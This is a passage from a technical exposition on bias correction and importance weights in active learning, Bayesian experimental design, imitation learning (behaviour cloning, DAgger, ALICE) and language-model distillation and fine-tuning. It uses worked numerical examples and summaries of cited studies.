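where $Q_t$ is 1 if the learner requested the label and 0 if it did not. An input contributes $\ell/p_t$ with probability $p_t$ and nothing otherwise, so its expected contribution is $\ell$, just as if the learner had labelled everything. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) points out that this correction can be exact because the algorithm sets the selection probabilities itself.

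Suppose $p_t$ never falls below some minimum $p_{\min}$, the loss lies between 0 and 1, and the class contains a finite number $|H|$ of models. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimate for every model in the class is within

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}}{p_{\min}}\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(2/\delta)}{T}}$$

of its true risk. The model with the lowest weighted loss therefore approaches the best model in the class. The proof does not assume that the class contains the truth. The argument also extends to many infinite classes, including thresholds on a line, so the guarantee covers Dasgupta and Hsu's example, where every threshold makes errors.

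### What small probabilities cost

A lower $p_{\min}$ saves labels but makes the estimates noisier. If an input has loss $\ell$, the variance of its weighted contribution is $\ell^2(1/p - 1)$. For a loss of 1, this is 9 when $p$ is 0.1 and 99 when $p$ is 0.01. Under the guarantee above, halving $p_{\min}$ quadruples the number of inputs the learner needs for the same accuracy.

Suppose a learner sees a stream of 900 cases of A and 100 of B, and labels every B but labels each A only with probability $p$. With $p = 1/9$, it labels 100 A's on average, along with the 100 B's. Each labelled A then gets 9 times the weight of a B, the same ratio as 1.8 to 0.2. If the number of labelled A's is within one standard deviation of its mean, the one-number model learns a value between 0.092 and 0.109, close to the intended 0.1.

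With $p = 0.01$, the learner labels only nine A's on average, and the same calculation gives a range of 0.077 to 0.143. This saves 91 of 200 labels but makes the answer much less certain. With $p = 0.001$, there is a 41% chance that the learner labels no A's, in which case the model learns 1. With $p = 0$, the model always learns 1, however long the stream is. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (2026), which derives new error bounds for this kind of learner, still assumes a minimum query probability.

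Beygelzimer and colleagues also give a rule for choosing $p_t$ that needs no fixed minimum. The learner keeps a set $H_t$ of candidate models whose weighted loss is close to the lowest so far, and allows a smaller gap as data accumulate. The query probability is the largest difference in loss that any two candidates could have on the new input:

$$p_t = \max_{f,g\in H_t}\;\max_y\;\big[\ell(f(x_t),y) - \ell(g(x_t),y)\big].$$

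The probability $p_t$ can be zero only if all the candidates would have the same loss as each other whatever the label is, so the label could not help to choose between them. When $p_t$ is small but positive, the weight $1/p_t$ is large, but the difference between two candidates' losses is at most $p_t$. The weighted difference is therefore never more than 1, which keeps comparisons between candidates stable even when the estimate of each candidate's own risk is noisy.

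In Dasgupta and Hsu's example, with a loss of 1 for each wrong label, $p_t$ is 1 for inputs on which the remaining thresholds disagree and 0 for the rest. The learner starts by labelling everything. With high probability it never discards the best threshold, so it keeps labelling group 2 until the data rule out the worse threshold in group 3.

### How many labels it saves

The saving depends on how good the best model in the class is. For many losses, Beygelzimer and colleagues bound the expected number of labels requested from $T$ inputs by a multiple of

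$$L^*T + \sqrt{T\ln(|H|T/\delta)},$$

apart from a constant on the second term. Here $L^*$ is the risk of the best model, and the multiple depends on the loss and on how quickly nearly optimal models come to agree with one another. If the best model has no loss, the bound grows only a little faster than the square root of the number of inputs. Otherwise the first term eventually dominates, and the learner may go on requesting labels for a constant fraction of the inputs.

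They also prove that no active learner can avoid this on every problem. On the hardest problems, active learning can reduce the number of labels by a factor of at most about $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the lowest error rate of any model in the class. If that rate is 10%, the saving is at most about tenfold, ignoring constant factors. A class that is too limited has a higher $\eta$, so it can also make active learning less useful.

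In practice, the method moderately reduced the number of labels needed. On 2,000 images of handwritten threes and fives, a linear classifier trained on less than a third of the labels did about as well as one trained on all of them. A simpler version set its query probabilities by how much ten decision trees disagreed, with a minimum of 0.1. On five standard datasets, it requested between 40% and 82% of the labels. Its error rate was within one percentage point of the fully labelled learner's on four datasets and 3.1 points lower on the fifth, which had only 230 test cases. These five comparisons don't include a random sample with the same number of labels, so they don't show how much of the reduction came from choosing inputs well.

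Researchers disagree about whether labels chosen for one kind of model can be reused to train another. Kimura and Hino cite a 2011 study by Beygelzimer and others suggesting that they can, and a 2012 study that found reuse infeasible. One likely difficulty is that a learner with a limited class of models stops requesting labels for inputs on which its candidate models agree, and a more flexible model may need those labels.

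### Choosing from a fixed pool

Often the learner has a fixed pool of $N$ unlabelled inputs and picks them one by one, never picking the same input twice. Weighting each pick by $1/(Nq)$, where $q$ is its probability, is then wrong because later picks represent only the part of the pool that is still unlabelled. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derive weights that allow for this. If the learner labels $M$ inputs in total and makes pick number $m$ with probability $q_m$, that example's weight is

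$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right).$$

The fraction inside the brackets is the probability of the pick under uniform selection divided by its actual probability. If selection is uniform, every weight is 1. The factor in front shrinks the correction as the learner labels more of the pool. The correction reaches zero when the learner labels everything, so every weight is then also 1. For the first of 100 picks from a pool of 1,000, an input that was ten times as likely to be picked as under uniform selection has a weight of 0.19, and one half as likely has a weight of 1.90.

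For any fixed model, the average loss with these weights is an unbiased estimate of the risk, as long as every unlabelled input has some chance of being selected at each step. Always picking the highest-scoring input breaks this condition, but having the learner pick at random a small fraction of the time restores it.

The correction can even make the estimate less noisy. If the probability of picking each example is proportional to its loss, the product of weight and loss is the same for every possible first pick, so a single label gives the exact average loss over the whole pool. No real learner can do this, since the losses depend on labels it does not have. But picking inputs with a high expected loss still reduces the noise somewhat.

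### Why the correction can hurt a large network

Farquhar and colleagues tested their weights on a straight line fitted to curved data and on a Bayesian neural network, which predicts with a distribution over parameters instead of a single setting. The network had about 80,000 parameters and classified images of handwritten digits, in a dataset with classes of unequal size and some wrong labels. The weights removed the bias from the estimated risk in both cases.

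Training with the weights brought the line close to the one fitted to the whole pool and lowered its test loss. For the network, training with the weights gave slightly higher test loss and lower accuracy, although the weighted risk estimate was unbiased and at least as precise as the unweighted one. The weights also made little difference or did slight harm on images of clothing, on balanced digits and with another kind of network.

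Farquhar and colleagues explain these results by two biases that cancel each other. An active learner picks unusually hard inputs, so the average loss on them overstates the risk. But the training loss also understates the risk, because the model fits the examples it trained on better than new ones. For the line, overfitting was small, and removing the selection bias clearly helped. For the network on digits, the two biases were similar in size, so removing one left the other uncorrected. On clothing, overfitting was much larger than the selection bias, and the correction hardly mattered.

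The measured biases fit this account but don't fully establish it. A bias that is the same for every model changes the estimated risk without changing which model has the lowest risk. For the cancellation to improve the trained network, the selection bias must penalize overfitting models more than others, and the experiments don't isolate that effect. Another reason to expect little benefit from correction is that the effect of weights fades in networks that fit all their training data. Farquhar and colleagues note that Byrd and Lipton's results agree with theirs.

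### Experiments designed with a wrong model

Scientists use active learning to choose experiments. In *Bayesian experimental design*, they start with a probability distribution over a model's parameters and update it after each result. They then choose the experiment with the highest *expected information gain*, meaning the one whose result should, on average, narrow the distribution the most. Because they use the same model to choose which data to collect and to interpret them, an error in the model can distort both the choice and the interpretation.

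When fitting a straight line to data with equal noise everywhere, the most informative inputs are the two ends of the range, because points far apart determine the slope most precisely. Suppose the truth is the parabola $y = x^2$ on $[0,2]$. Running half the experiments at 0 and half at 2 gives the line $2x$, whose mean squared error over the interval is 0.533. The best line, $2x - 0.667$, has an error of 0.089. The poor fit can't be detected from the collected data, because the line $2x$ fits them perfectly apart from noise. Reweighting the data can't correct it either, because none of the points come from the middle of the range.

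Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, found a similar pattern in simulations where the true function was quadratic. With a quadratic or cubic model, choosing inputs by information gain lowered the risk faster than random sampling did, and both methods ended at the same risk. With a linear model, choosing by information gain ended at a higher risk than random sampling. The excess over the risk of the best line grew with the misfit.

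They also simulated people choosing whether to accept gambles, which is closer to the problem of deciding which human judgements to collect. The model assumed that people maximize expected utility, but the simulated people followed prospect theory, a more realistic account of how people treat gains, losses and probabilities. Again, choosing the most informative gambles led to worse predictions than choosing gambles at random.

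Assuming ten times as much noise removed the disadvantage in the linear simulations. Almost all of the improvement came from the wider predictions, since it was nearly as large when the original inputs were kept. Log loss divides squared errors by the assumed variance, so the same error in the line adds less to the loss when the model assumes more noise. The result therefore doesn't show that the fitted line was much better.

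Representative inputs are one remedy, but Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, argue that the direction of the errors matters too. Let $f^*$ be the true function, $\bar f$ the best model in the class and $\hat f$ the fitted model. The target error is

$$E\big[(\bar f - f^*)^2\big] + E\big[(\hat f - \bar f)^2\big] + 2\,E\big[(\bar f - f^*)(\hat f - \bar f)\big].$$

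The first term is the unavoidable misfit, and the second comes from fitting unrepresentative data or too little of it. The third is negative if the fitted model tends to differ from the best one in the direction of the truth, so that the two errors partly cancel. Tang and colleagues' method scores each possible input by its information gain, by how representative the data would remain after adding it, and by an estimate of whether it would help the errors cancel.

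Their method had the lowest error in three simulated problems: fitting a line to a curve, locating the sources of a signal, and choosing when to take blood samples after giving a drug. In the last two, it chose the least representative inputs of any method compared, so representativeness can't explain its success there. Cancellation can't be the whole explanation either, because the method also did best when the model was a line. For an unrestricted linear model, the third term is always zero, as in the parabola example, where the first two are 0.089 and 0.444.

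Other researchers change the inference as well as the choice of inputs. In *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025) replace the likelihood in the Bayesian update with a suitable loss, and find that this can help when the data contain outliers or the assumptions about noise are wrong. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) treats the choice of inputs as a game against a worst case, much as DRO does.

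### When the bias is worth keeping

If the model is nearly right, the bias from selection may be smaller than the variance added by correcting it with weights. *Active Learning for Misspecified Models* (Sugiyama, 2005) calculates how nearly right the model must be for linear regression. Suppose the true function is the best model in the class plus $\delta\,r(x)$, where $r$ is the part that no model in the class can represent. Without weights, selection adds a squared bias of order $\delta^2$ that does not shrink with more labels, while the variance from $n$ labels is of order $1/n$. Leaving out the weights is therefore justified if $\delta$ is small compared with $1/\sqrt{n}$.

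He tested this by fitting a quadratic to 100 noisy points from $1 - x + x^2 + \delta x^3$. Each active method set the spread of its inputs using a criterion suited to its way of fitting. The table gives the average squared error beyond that of the best quadratic, multiplied by 1,000.

| Method | $\delta = 0$ | $\delta = 0.04$ | $\delta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active, unweighted | 1.34 | 3.27 | 303 |
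| Active, correction weights | 1.99 | 2.02 | 5.94 |
| Random sampling, unweighted | 2.60 | 2.62 | 6.87 |

Unweighted active learning is clearly best when the model is exactly right. With $\delta = 0.04$, the true curve looks almost the same on a graph, but the unweighted method is already worse than random sampling. Its bias grows with $\delta^2$, so from these figures it should stop beating the weighted method at a $\delta$ of about 0.023. With 10,000 labels instead of 100, the variance would be a hundredth as large and this limit would fall to about 0.0023. The case for leaving out the weights is therefore strongest when labels are few, because with more labels the model must be closer to the truth for the unweighted method to do better.

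On eight more realistic datasets, with 1,000 labels each, the weighted method beat random sampling every time. The unweighted method beat the weighted one on three of them, and Sugiyama suspects that the model was almost correct in those cases. On the other five, the unweighted method did no better than random sampling.

The best choice may also lie between full correction and none. *Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision* (2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, some biased way of selecting and weighting examples beats the best unbiased one when the selected fraction is small enough. The biased scheme in the proof differs only slightly from the unbiased one, so the result doesn't imply that dropping the weights altogether is best.

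Farquhar and colleagues recommend correcting the selection bias when using actively chosen labels to measure a finished model's risk, regardless of the training weights. The model no longer changes at that point, so there is no overfitting for the bias to offset.

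## Imitation by a learner that cannot match its demonstrator

A learner that drives a car or writes a text affects which inputs it receives, as an active learner does, because each action changes the situation it faces next. If it learned by copying a *demonstrator*, a person or system whose behaviour it imitates, any difference between their behaviour can lead it into situations that were rare in the demonstrations. Errors in those situations counted little in training but may make up most of the learner's errors in use.

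### Visit frequencies as weights

A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation, or *state*. A policy $\pi$ that runs for $T$ steps visits state $s$ with average frequency

$$d_\pi(s) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} P_\pi(s_t = s).$$

Training on recorded demonstrations weights each state by how often the demonstrator visited it, but when the learner acts on its own, the effect of an error in a state depends on how often the learner visits that state.

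Suppose a car is either centred in its lane or drifting towards the edge at every step. The demonstrator drives straight when the car is centred and always steers back when it drifts. A centred car starts to drift about once in a hundred steps, so the demonstrator's car is centred 99% of the time. The learner gets the same camera image in both states, so it can learn only one probability of steering back.

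Under log loss, the learner's best probability of steering back equals the drifting state's share of the training weight. Training on the demonstrator's records therefore gives the learner a 1% chance of steering back, and once its car drifts, it usually goes on drifting. Over a 240-step drive that starts centred, the car is centred about 60% of the time and drifting the other 40%, assuming needless steering does no harm. Training on this mix of states instead, with the demonstrator's action as the label in each, would give a 40% chance of steering back. A learner with a better camera could have a separate probability for each state, so it would learn the right action in both from either mix.

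The new learner then has visit frequencies of its own:

| Chance of steering back | Time spent drifting | Steps on which it disagrees with the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 40% |
| 9% | 9% | 17% |
| 40% | 2% | 40% |
| 100% | 1% | 99% |

A learner that steers back 9% of the time also drifts about 9% of the time, so training on its own states would leave it unchanged. This learner disagrees with the demonstrator nearly as rarely as possible. But the learner in the last row is the best of the four at staying in the lane, although it almost never acts like the demonstrator.

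### Behaviour cloning and DAgger

*Behaviour cloning* is ordinary supervised learning on the states that the demonstrator visits. Suppose a cloned policy chooses the wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ on those states. At each of $T$ steps, the chance that it makes its first mistake is at most $\varepsilon$, and after that it may be in unfamiliar states and make a mistake at every remaining step. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most

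$$\varepsilon\,(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1) \approx \tfrac12 T^2\varepsilon.$$

With 240 steps and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001, this is 29 mistakes, compared with 0.24 if the learner always faced the demonstrator's states. In the lane example, the first learner disagrees with the demonstrator on 2% of the demonstrator's states, or about 5 in 240 steps, but on about 96 of the 240 steps when it drives.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, describe a common failure in self-driving. A human driver who is braking usually keeps braking, so the previous action predicts the next one very well. A cloned policy learns to rely on the previous action, and after braking once by mistake it keeps braking. Spencer and colleagues argue that when the learner observes all the relevant variables, such failures come from limited data or a misspecified policy class, and the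 resulting errors become concentrated in states that the learner then visits often. Other researchers had attributed these failures to confusion between causes and correlations.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). It works as follows:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
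2. Let the learner act, with the demonstrator taking over some of the time.
3. Ask the demonstrator which action was right in each state visited.
4. Add these labelled states to all the earlier data.
5. Train a new policy on everything, and return to step 2.

In the notation of *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018), the policy that acts in round $t$ is $\beta_t\pi_D + (1-\beta_t)\hat\pi_t$, where $\pi_D$ is the demonstrator's policy, $\hat\pi_t$ is the learner's, and $\beta_t$ is the demonstrator's share of the mixture.

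The lane example shows why DAgger keeps the old data. If a learner trained only on the latest states, its chance of steering back would go from 1% to 40%, then to 2%, then to 26%. If each round instead adds an equal amount of data to the pool, the chance goes from 1% to 20%, then to 15%, then to 13%, and continues towards 9%.

If the final policy has an error rate of $\varepsilon$ on its own states, its extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. This value is small when a driver can easily recover from a mistake and large on the edge of a cliff. Ross and his co-authors found that DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game, where a human was the demonstrator, and at playing Super Mario Bros., where a planning program was. The drawback is that somebody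 must keep labelling states with the right action, which human drivers find hard to do while somebody else's steering determines what happens.

### Three regimes

Whether a designer needs these extra labels depends on what the learner can represent and which states the demonstrator has visited. Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes, assuming unlimited data.

In the *easy* regime, the policy class contains the demonstrator's policy. Cloning can then reduce $\varepsilon$ to zero, so there are no errors to compound, and the difference in visit frequencies does not matter.

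In the *hard* regime, the learner's policy class does not contain the demonstrator's policy, and the learner reaches some states that the demonstrator never visits. These states have zero weight in the demonstrations, so no reweighting can help. In the worst case, errors that grow with $T^2$ are unavoidable unless the demonstrator labels the states that the learner visits.

Spencer and colleagues call the regime between these two *Goldilocks*. The class is still misspecified, but the learner visits no state more than $C$ times as often as the demonstrator does. The extra cost of cloning is at most the smaller of $TCu\varepsilon$ and $T^2\varepsilon$. In the lane example, $C$ is 40, because the learner's car drifts 40% of the time and the demonstrator's 1%. If each disagreement costs 1, $u$ is also 1 and the bound is 190 disagreements, about twice the actual 96.

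In the Goldilocks regime, the demonstrations already contain the necessary labels but in the wrong proportions. Spencer and colleagues propose ALICE, a family of methods that adjust for the difference without asking the demonstrator again. The simplest version weights each recorded state by

$$w(s) = \frac{d_L(s)}{d_D(s)},$$

the learner's visit frequency divided by the demonstrator's. These are correction weights whose target distribution depends on the policy that they help to train. In the lane example, the first learner's weights would be 0.61 for centred states and 40 for drifting ones. ALICE runs the learner in a simulator to estimate its visit frequencies, retrains it on reweighted demonstrations, and repeats, pooling the losses from all rounds as DAgger pools data. The ratio can be very uneven, so in practice Spencer and colleagues often temper it.

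With exact weights, the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$, the same form as DAgger's bound. Here $\varepsilon$ is the error on the learner's own states, which may be much larger than cloning's error on the demonstrator's states if the class is misspecified. In the lane example, cloning has an error of 2% on the demonstrator's states, while no learner can get below about 17% on the states it visits itself. Matching the visit frequencies reduces disagreements from about 96 to 41 per drive, a smaller gain than one would expect from replacing $T^2$ with $T$.

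Cloning did too well on standard tests for Spencer and colleagues to show that ALICE beats it. With 25 demonstrations, cloning scored 5,349 on a simulated walking task, where the demonstrator scored 5,496, and 4,605 on a running task, where the demonstrator scored 4,487. They conclude that these tests belong to the easy regime, and that earlier reports of poor cloning were often due to weak optimization or an unsuitable policy class.

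### Log loss when the class contains the demonstrator

With limited data, the learner makes some errors even in the easy regime. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that these need not compound if the learner trains with log loss. Let the total reward for an episode lie between 0 and $R$, and let the policy class $\Pi$ be finite and contain the demonstrator's policy. If the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, a policy cloned from $n$ demonstrations loses at most

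$$\frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

in expected reward. The number of steps does not appear. With a million policies, 1,000 demonstrations, $R = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the loss is at most 0.14, whether the task takes ten steps or ten thousand.

The proof compares whole episodes. Until their first disagreement, the learner and the demonstrator visit the same states, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is acting. Log loss suits this argument because the log losses at each step add up to the log loss on the whole sequence of actions. The earlier bound for cloning, based on counting wrong actions, is larger by a factor of the number of steps.

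If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, $R$ equals the number of steps $H$, so the loss grows in proportion to $H$. Foster and colleagues proved that no method can do better on every problem, even if the learner can ask the demonstrator for labels online and easily recover from mistakes. Online labels can still help when the policy has separate parameters for each time step, because the policy class then grows with $H$. If the demonstrator's policy is stochastic, the number of demonstrations needed may grow with $H^2$, with or without online labels.

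In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall stayed the same or shrank slightly as episodes got longer. For text generation, performance also largely did not depend on length, with some exceptions.

### Next-token prediction with a limited model

Training a language model to predict the next token is also behavior cloning, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. When the model class does not contain the true distribution, minimizing log loss can produce a model that generates much worse text than another model in the class.

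Suppose each prompt has one right answer, 500 tokens long, and the class contains only two models. Model 1 is perfect on 99% of prompts, but on the rest it gives each right token a probability of only 37%, for a log loss of 1 per token. Model 2 gives every right token a probability of 99.1% on all prompts, for a log loss of 0.009 per token. Model 1's loss averages 0.01 per token over all prompts, so training selects model 2. Yet model 1 writes a flawless answer to 99% of prompts, and model 2 to only 1%, because $0.991^{500} \approx 0.01$. The log loss is 500 times as large when every right token in an answer gets a low probability as when only one gets an equally low probability, although either may ruin the answer.

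Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, analyse this problem. They measure the difference between the learner's texts and the demonstrator's by the squared Hellinger distance, $D^2$, which is small only if the two distributions over whole texts are close. They ask for a guarantee of the form

$$D^2(\text{learner}) \le C_{\text{apx}}\,\min_{\pi\in\Pi} D^2(\pi) + (\text{a term that vanishes with more data}).$$

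For ordinary log loss, the factor $C_{\text{apx}}$ can grow in proportion to the length $H$. If the demonstrator never gives a token more than $W$ times the probability that a model in the class gives it, $C_{\text{apx}}$ is at most about $H\ln W$ divided by the allowed failure probability. Adding a cross-validation step removes the division by the failure probability. If the learner has access to the demonstrator's probabilities, as when a small model is trained to imitate a large one, mixing them into the loss makes the bound $W$ unnecessary.

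These changes do not remove the dependence on $H$. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that a method that fits each token's distribution in turn must have a factor of order $H$ on some problems, even if it is given the demonstrator's exact probabilities. Their example has separate parameters for each position and an exponentially small misfit, so we can infer little from it about the size of the effect in ordinary language models.

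A different method has a constant factor. The *ρ-estimator* compares models by the probabilities they give to whole demonstrations and limits how much any one demonstration can count. If $x$ is the ratio of the two probabilities, a demonstration contributes

$$\tau(x) = \frac{\sqrt{1/x}-1}{\sqrt{1/x}+1},$$

which always lies between −1 and 1. The method selects the model whose total is lowest against its strongest rival. In the example, model 1 scores −0.81 against model 2 on 99% of prompts and nearly 1 on the rest, an average of −0.79, so it wins.

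The information needed to avoid the problem is therefore in the demonstrations, but using it may take too much computation. For a simple class of language models with fixed features, a standard cryptographic assumption implies that no efficient algorithm can bring the factor far below $H$ in general. When there are only two possible tokens, an algorithm can divide the factor by any chosen constant, but the computation required rises steeply with the constant.

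### Practising in states the learner can reach

Robots often cannot match their demonstrators for reasons that more parameters would not fix. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) mention self-driving cars that cannot recognize hand gestures at a junction and humanoid robots whose bodies cannot reproduce human movements. Such a learner must make some mistakes, and demonstrations alone may not show which ones are harmful. In the lane example, they do not show that needless steering is harmless.

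One of their methods, STILE, assumes that the designer can calculate which states and actions each policy would lead to. It selects a policy whose visit frequencies are close to the demonstrator's. With $N$ demonstrated state-action pairs, its loss of reward is at most

$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma}\,\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\lVert d_\pi - d_D\rVert_1$$

plus a term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$. The frequencies here cover states and actions together, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ plays the role of the number of steps. The misfit is multiplied by this length only once, so it does not compound quadratically. But the result concerns the amount of data, and the method is not meant to be computationally efficient.

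For practical use, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues turn to *inverse reinforcement learning*, which repeatedly learns a reward that distinguishes the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's and trains the learner to increase it. To save time, earlier researchers started the learner's practice runs in states from the demonstrations. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that starting there avoids quadratic compounding under a condition called *reward-agnostic policy completeness*. Roughly, the class must contain policies that can improve almost as well as an unrestricted policy could on the demonstrator's states, but it need not contain the demonstrator's policy.

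The starting states also act as weights, because they determine where the learner improves. A robot might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point, but this practice is useless if it can never reach that point itself. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore add starting states from other data, such as imperfect attempts by robots. They prove that this helps when the added states cover those that the best achievable policy would visit. Their experiments on simulated control and movement tasks, with several kinds of misspecification, agree with this.

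### A limit even for one-step tasks

Developers often use imitation to transfer skills from a strong language model, the demonstrator, to a smaller one, the *student*. In supervised fine-tuning, the student learns from answers written by the demonstrator. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the answers and is trained using the probabilities the demonstrator assigns to them. On-policy distillation often works better, and a standard explanation is that it prevents compounding errors.

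Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, argue that the student's limits matter more. They first trained copies of the student's starting model with reinforcement learning and used them as demonstrators, so that the student could certainly represent them. The tasks were Countdown, a number puzzle, and two collections of mathematics problems, and the models had 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Students fine-tuned on the demonstrators' answers matched the demonstrators, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster. This agrees with Foster and colleagues' theory.

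The fine-tuned student fell well short of the demonstrator when the answers did not come from a trained copy of the student. For Countdown, the answers were ready-made solutions. For GSM8K, one of the mathematics collections, they came from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a much larger model that solves over 95% of the problems. The student's score on the knowledge test MMLU also fell by more than 2 points, compared with at most 0.5 when the demonstrator was a trained copy.

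This comparison does not isolate capacity, because a demonstrator trained from the student's starting model is also likely to write like the student, which leaves the student less to change. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether a larger student or longer training would close the gap, and they did not run on-policy distillation with the same outside demonstrators. They rely on earlier studies for the claim that on-policy distillation has an advantage in such cases.

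Zhang and colleagues isolate the limit more clearly in their theory by treating a complete answer as a single action, so errors cannot compound over later steps. Suppose the demonstrator nearly always gives a correct answer that the student cannot produce. The student can produce two other answers, one correct and one wrong, and the demonstrator gives that correct one once in 1,000 times. After 100 demonstrations for the same prompt, there is a 90% chance that the student has seen only the answer it cannot produce. It must then guess between the two it can, so its overall chance of being right is about 55%.

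In general, let $C$ be the largest ratio of the best student's probability for an answer to the demonstrator's. For any method that learns only from $N$ recorded demonstrations, there are problems on which the expected loss of reward is at least a constant times

$$\min\left\{1,\;\frac{C\,\ln|\Pi|}{N}\right\}.$$

If the student can represent the demonstrator, $C$ is 1. Otherwise $C$ can be arbitrarily large, even when both the demonstrator and the best student are always right.

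An online student can propose each of its two answers and learn that the demonstrator gives one a probability of 0.001 and the other 0. The advantage comes partly from this richer feedback, since a student that could ask only for more sample answers to the prompt would be no better off than before. The online guarantee also depends on the student's starting model, because a student that rarely produces a good answer will rarely get to ask about one.

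### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Supervised fine-tuning and on-policy distillation also lead to different compromises because they average over different answers. With unlimited data, fine-tuning minimizes the *forward* Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the demonstrator $\pi_D$ to the student $\pi$, while on-policy distillation usually minimizes the *reverse* divergence:

$$\text{forward: } E_{y\sim\pi_D}\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi_D(y)}{\pi(y)}\right],\qquad \text{reverse: } E_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_D(y)}\right].$$

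The forward version heavily penalizes the student for making one of the demonstrator's answers very unlikely, while the reverse version heavily penalizes it for giving answers the demonstrator would hardly ever give.

Suppose a problem has two solutions, each with two steps. The demonstrator uses algebra for both steps half the time and geometry for both steps half the time. An answer that mixes the two methods is wrong. The student has so little capacity that its choice at the second step cannot depend on its choice at the first. Minimizing forward KL makes the student choose algebra with probability 50% at each step. It covers both of the demonstrator's solutions, but half of its answers are mixtures and therefore wrong. Minimizing reverse KL makes it always choose algebra or always choose geometry. All its answers are then right, but it never produces the other solution. A student that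 could remember its first step would learn the demonstrator's distribution exactly by minimizing either KL.

Minimizing reverse KL doesn't always produce a good student. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, an answer is a point $(x,y)$, and it earns a reward of 1 if $y\ge 0$. The demonstrator's answers follow a bell curve centred on $(-2,2)$. A student whose centre must have $x=0$ can still match $y=2$, and 97.7% of its answers earn the reward. For a student whose centre must have $x=y$, the closest match is $(0,0)$, and only half of its answers earn the reward. All the bell curves have the same shape, so forward KL would give the same centres. The second student does badly because trying to match $x$, which doesn't affect the reward, prevents it from matching $y$. It could get close to a perfect reward by moving far up the line $x=y$, but it would then resemble the demonstrator less.

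To make this general, Zhang and colleagues split the demonstrator's feedback on an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ into three parts:

$$f(\pi_D(y\mid x)) = \alpha\,r(x,y) + h(x,y) + b(x).$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $h$ contains the demonstrator's other preferences, such as style, and $b$ does not depend on the answer. On-policy distillation uses the logarithm for $f$, with an extra term that rewards variety. Suppose no student whose average feedback is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible can gain more than $\delta$ from $h$ compared with a good reference student. Then any such student's reward is at most $(\epsilon+\delta)/\alpha$ below the reference student's. Online imitation can therefore work even if the student remains very different from the demonstrator, as long as the demonstrator's other preferences don't lead the student away from high-reward answers.

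Such differences can be large without a large loss in performance. On two sets of competition problems, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and a student with 8 billion parameters differed by about 30% in the distribution of answer lengths, but by only 5.5 points in accuracy. The choice of demonstrator also matters. A student with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 25.0% to 32.8% with one 7-billion-parameter demonstrator, but only to 27.1% with another of the same size. The estimated bound was smaller for the better demonstrator, as the theory predicts, but Zhang and colleagues calculated it from the trained students and their rewards, so it explains the result only after the fact.

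### Weights on whole demonstrations

Developers can also change the compromise by reweighting the demonstrations. If algebra has 90% of the weight in the two-step problem, forward KL makes the limited student choose algebra with probability 90% at each step, and 82% of its answers are right. Reweighting also makes a student that can remember its first step use algebra 90% of the time instead of 50%. These weights depend on the answer, so they change the target itself.

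Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, use such weights deliberately. Developers often collect answers from a reference model, keep the successful ones and fine-tune on them. Qin and Springenberg show that this maximizes a lower bound on the expected reward, which becomes looser as the new model moves away from the reference. To tighten it, they weight each successful answer by

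$$w(y) = \frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where $q$ is a delayed copy of the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model.

In their example, pulling a left lever succeeds half the time and pulling a right lever always succeeds. The reference policy chooses between them at random, so the successful records contain twice as many right pulls as left pulls. Ordinary fine-tuning produces a policy that copies this ratio and succeeds 5/6 of the time. With the weights, each complete round of training doubles the odds of pulling right, from 2:1 to 4:1, 8:1 and so on, until the policy almost always pulls right. This shift isn't caused by limited capacity, because the policy class contains every possible mixture of the two actions.

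Ackermann and colleagues used a similar ratio to weight the data when retraining reward models. Those models take answers as inputs, so the weights did not change the correct prediction for each pair. When a model learns to write answers, the answers are its outputs, so weighting by the same kind of ratio changes what it should learn.

Qin and Springenberg fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 selected solutions. Weighting raised its score on a 30-problem mathematics competition from 56.7% to 66.7% (three more problems) and its score on a set of difficult science questions from 60.6% to 64.1%. They did not have the probabilities assigned by the model that wrote the solutions, so they used the student model before fine-tuning as the reference and limited the weights. On simulated robot control, the gains over a similar method without these weights were mostly small.

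### Weights on single tokens

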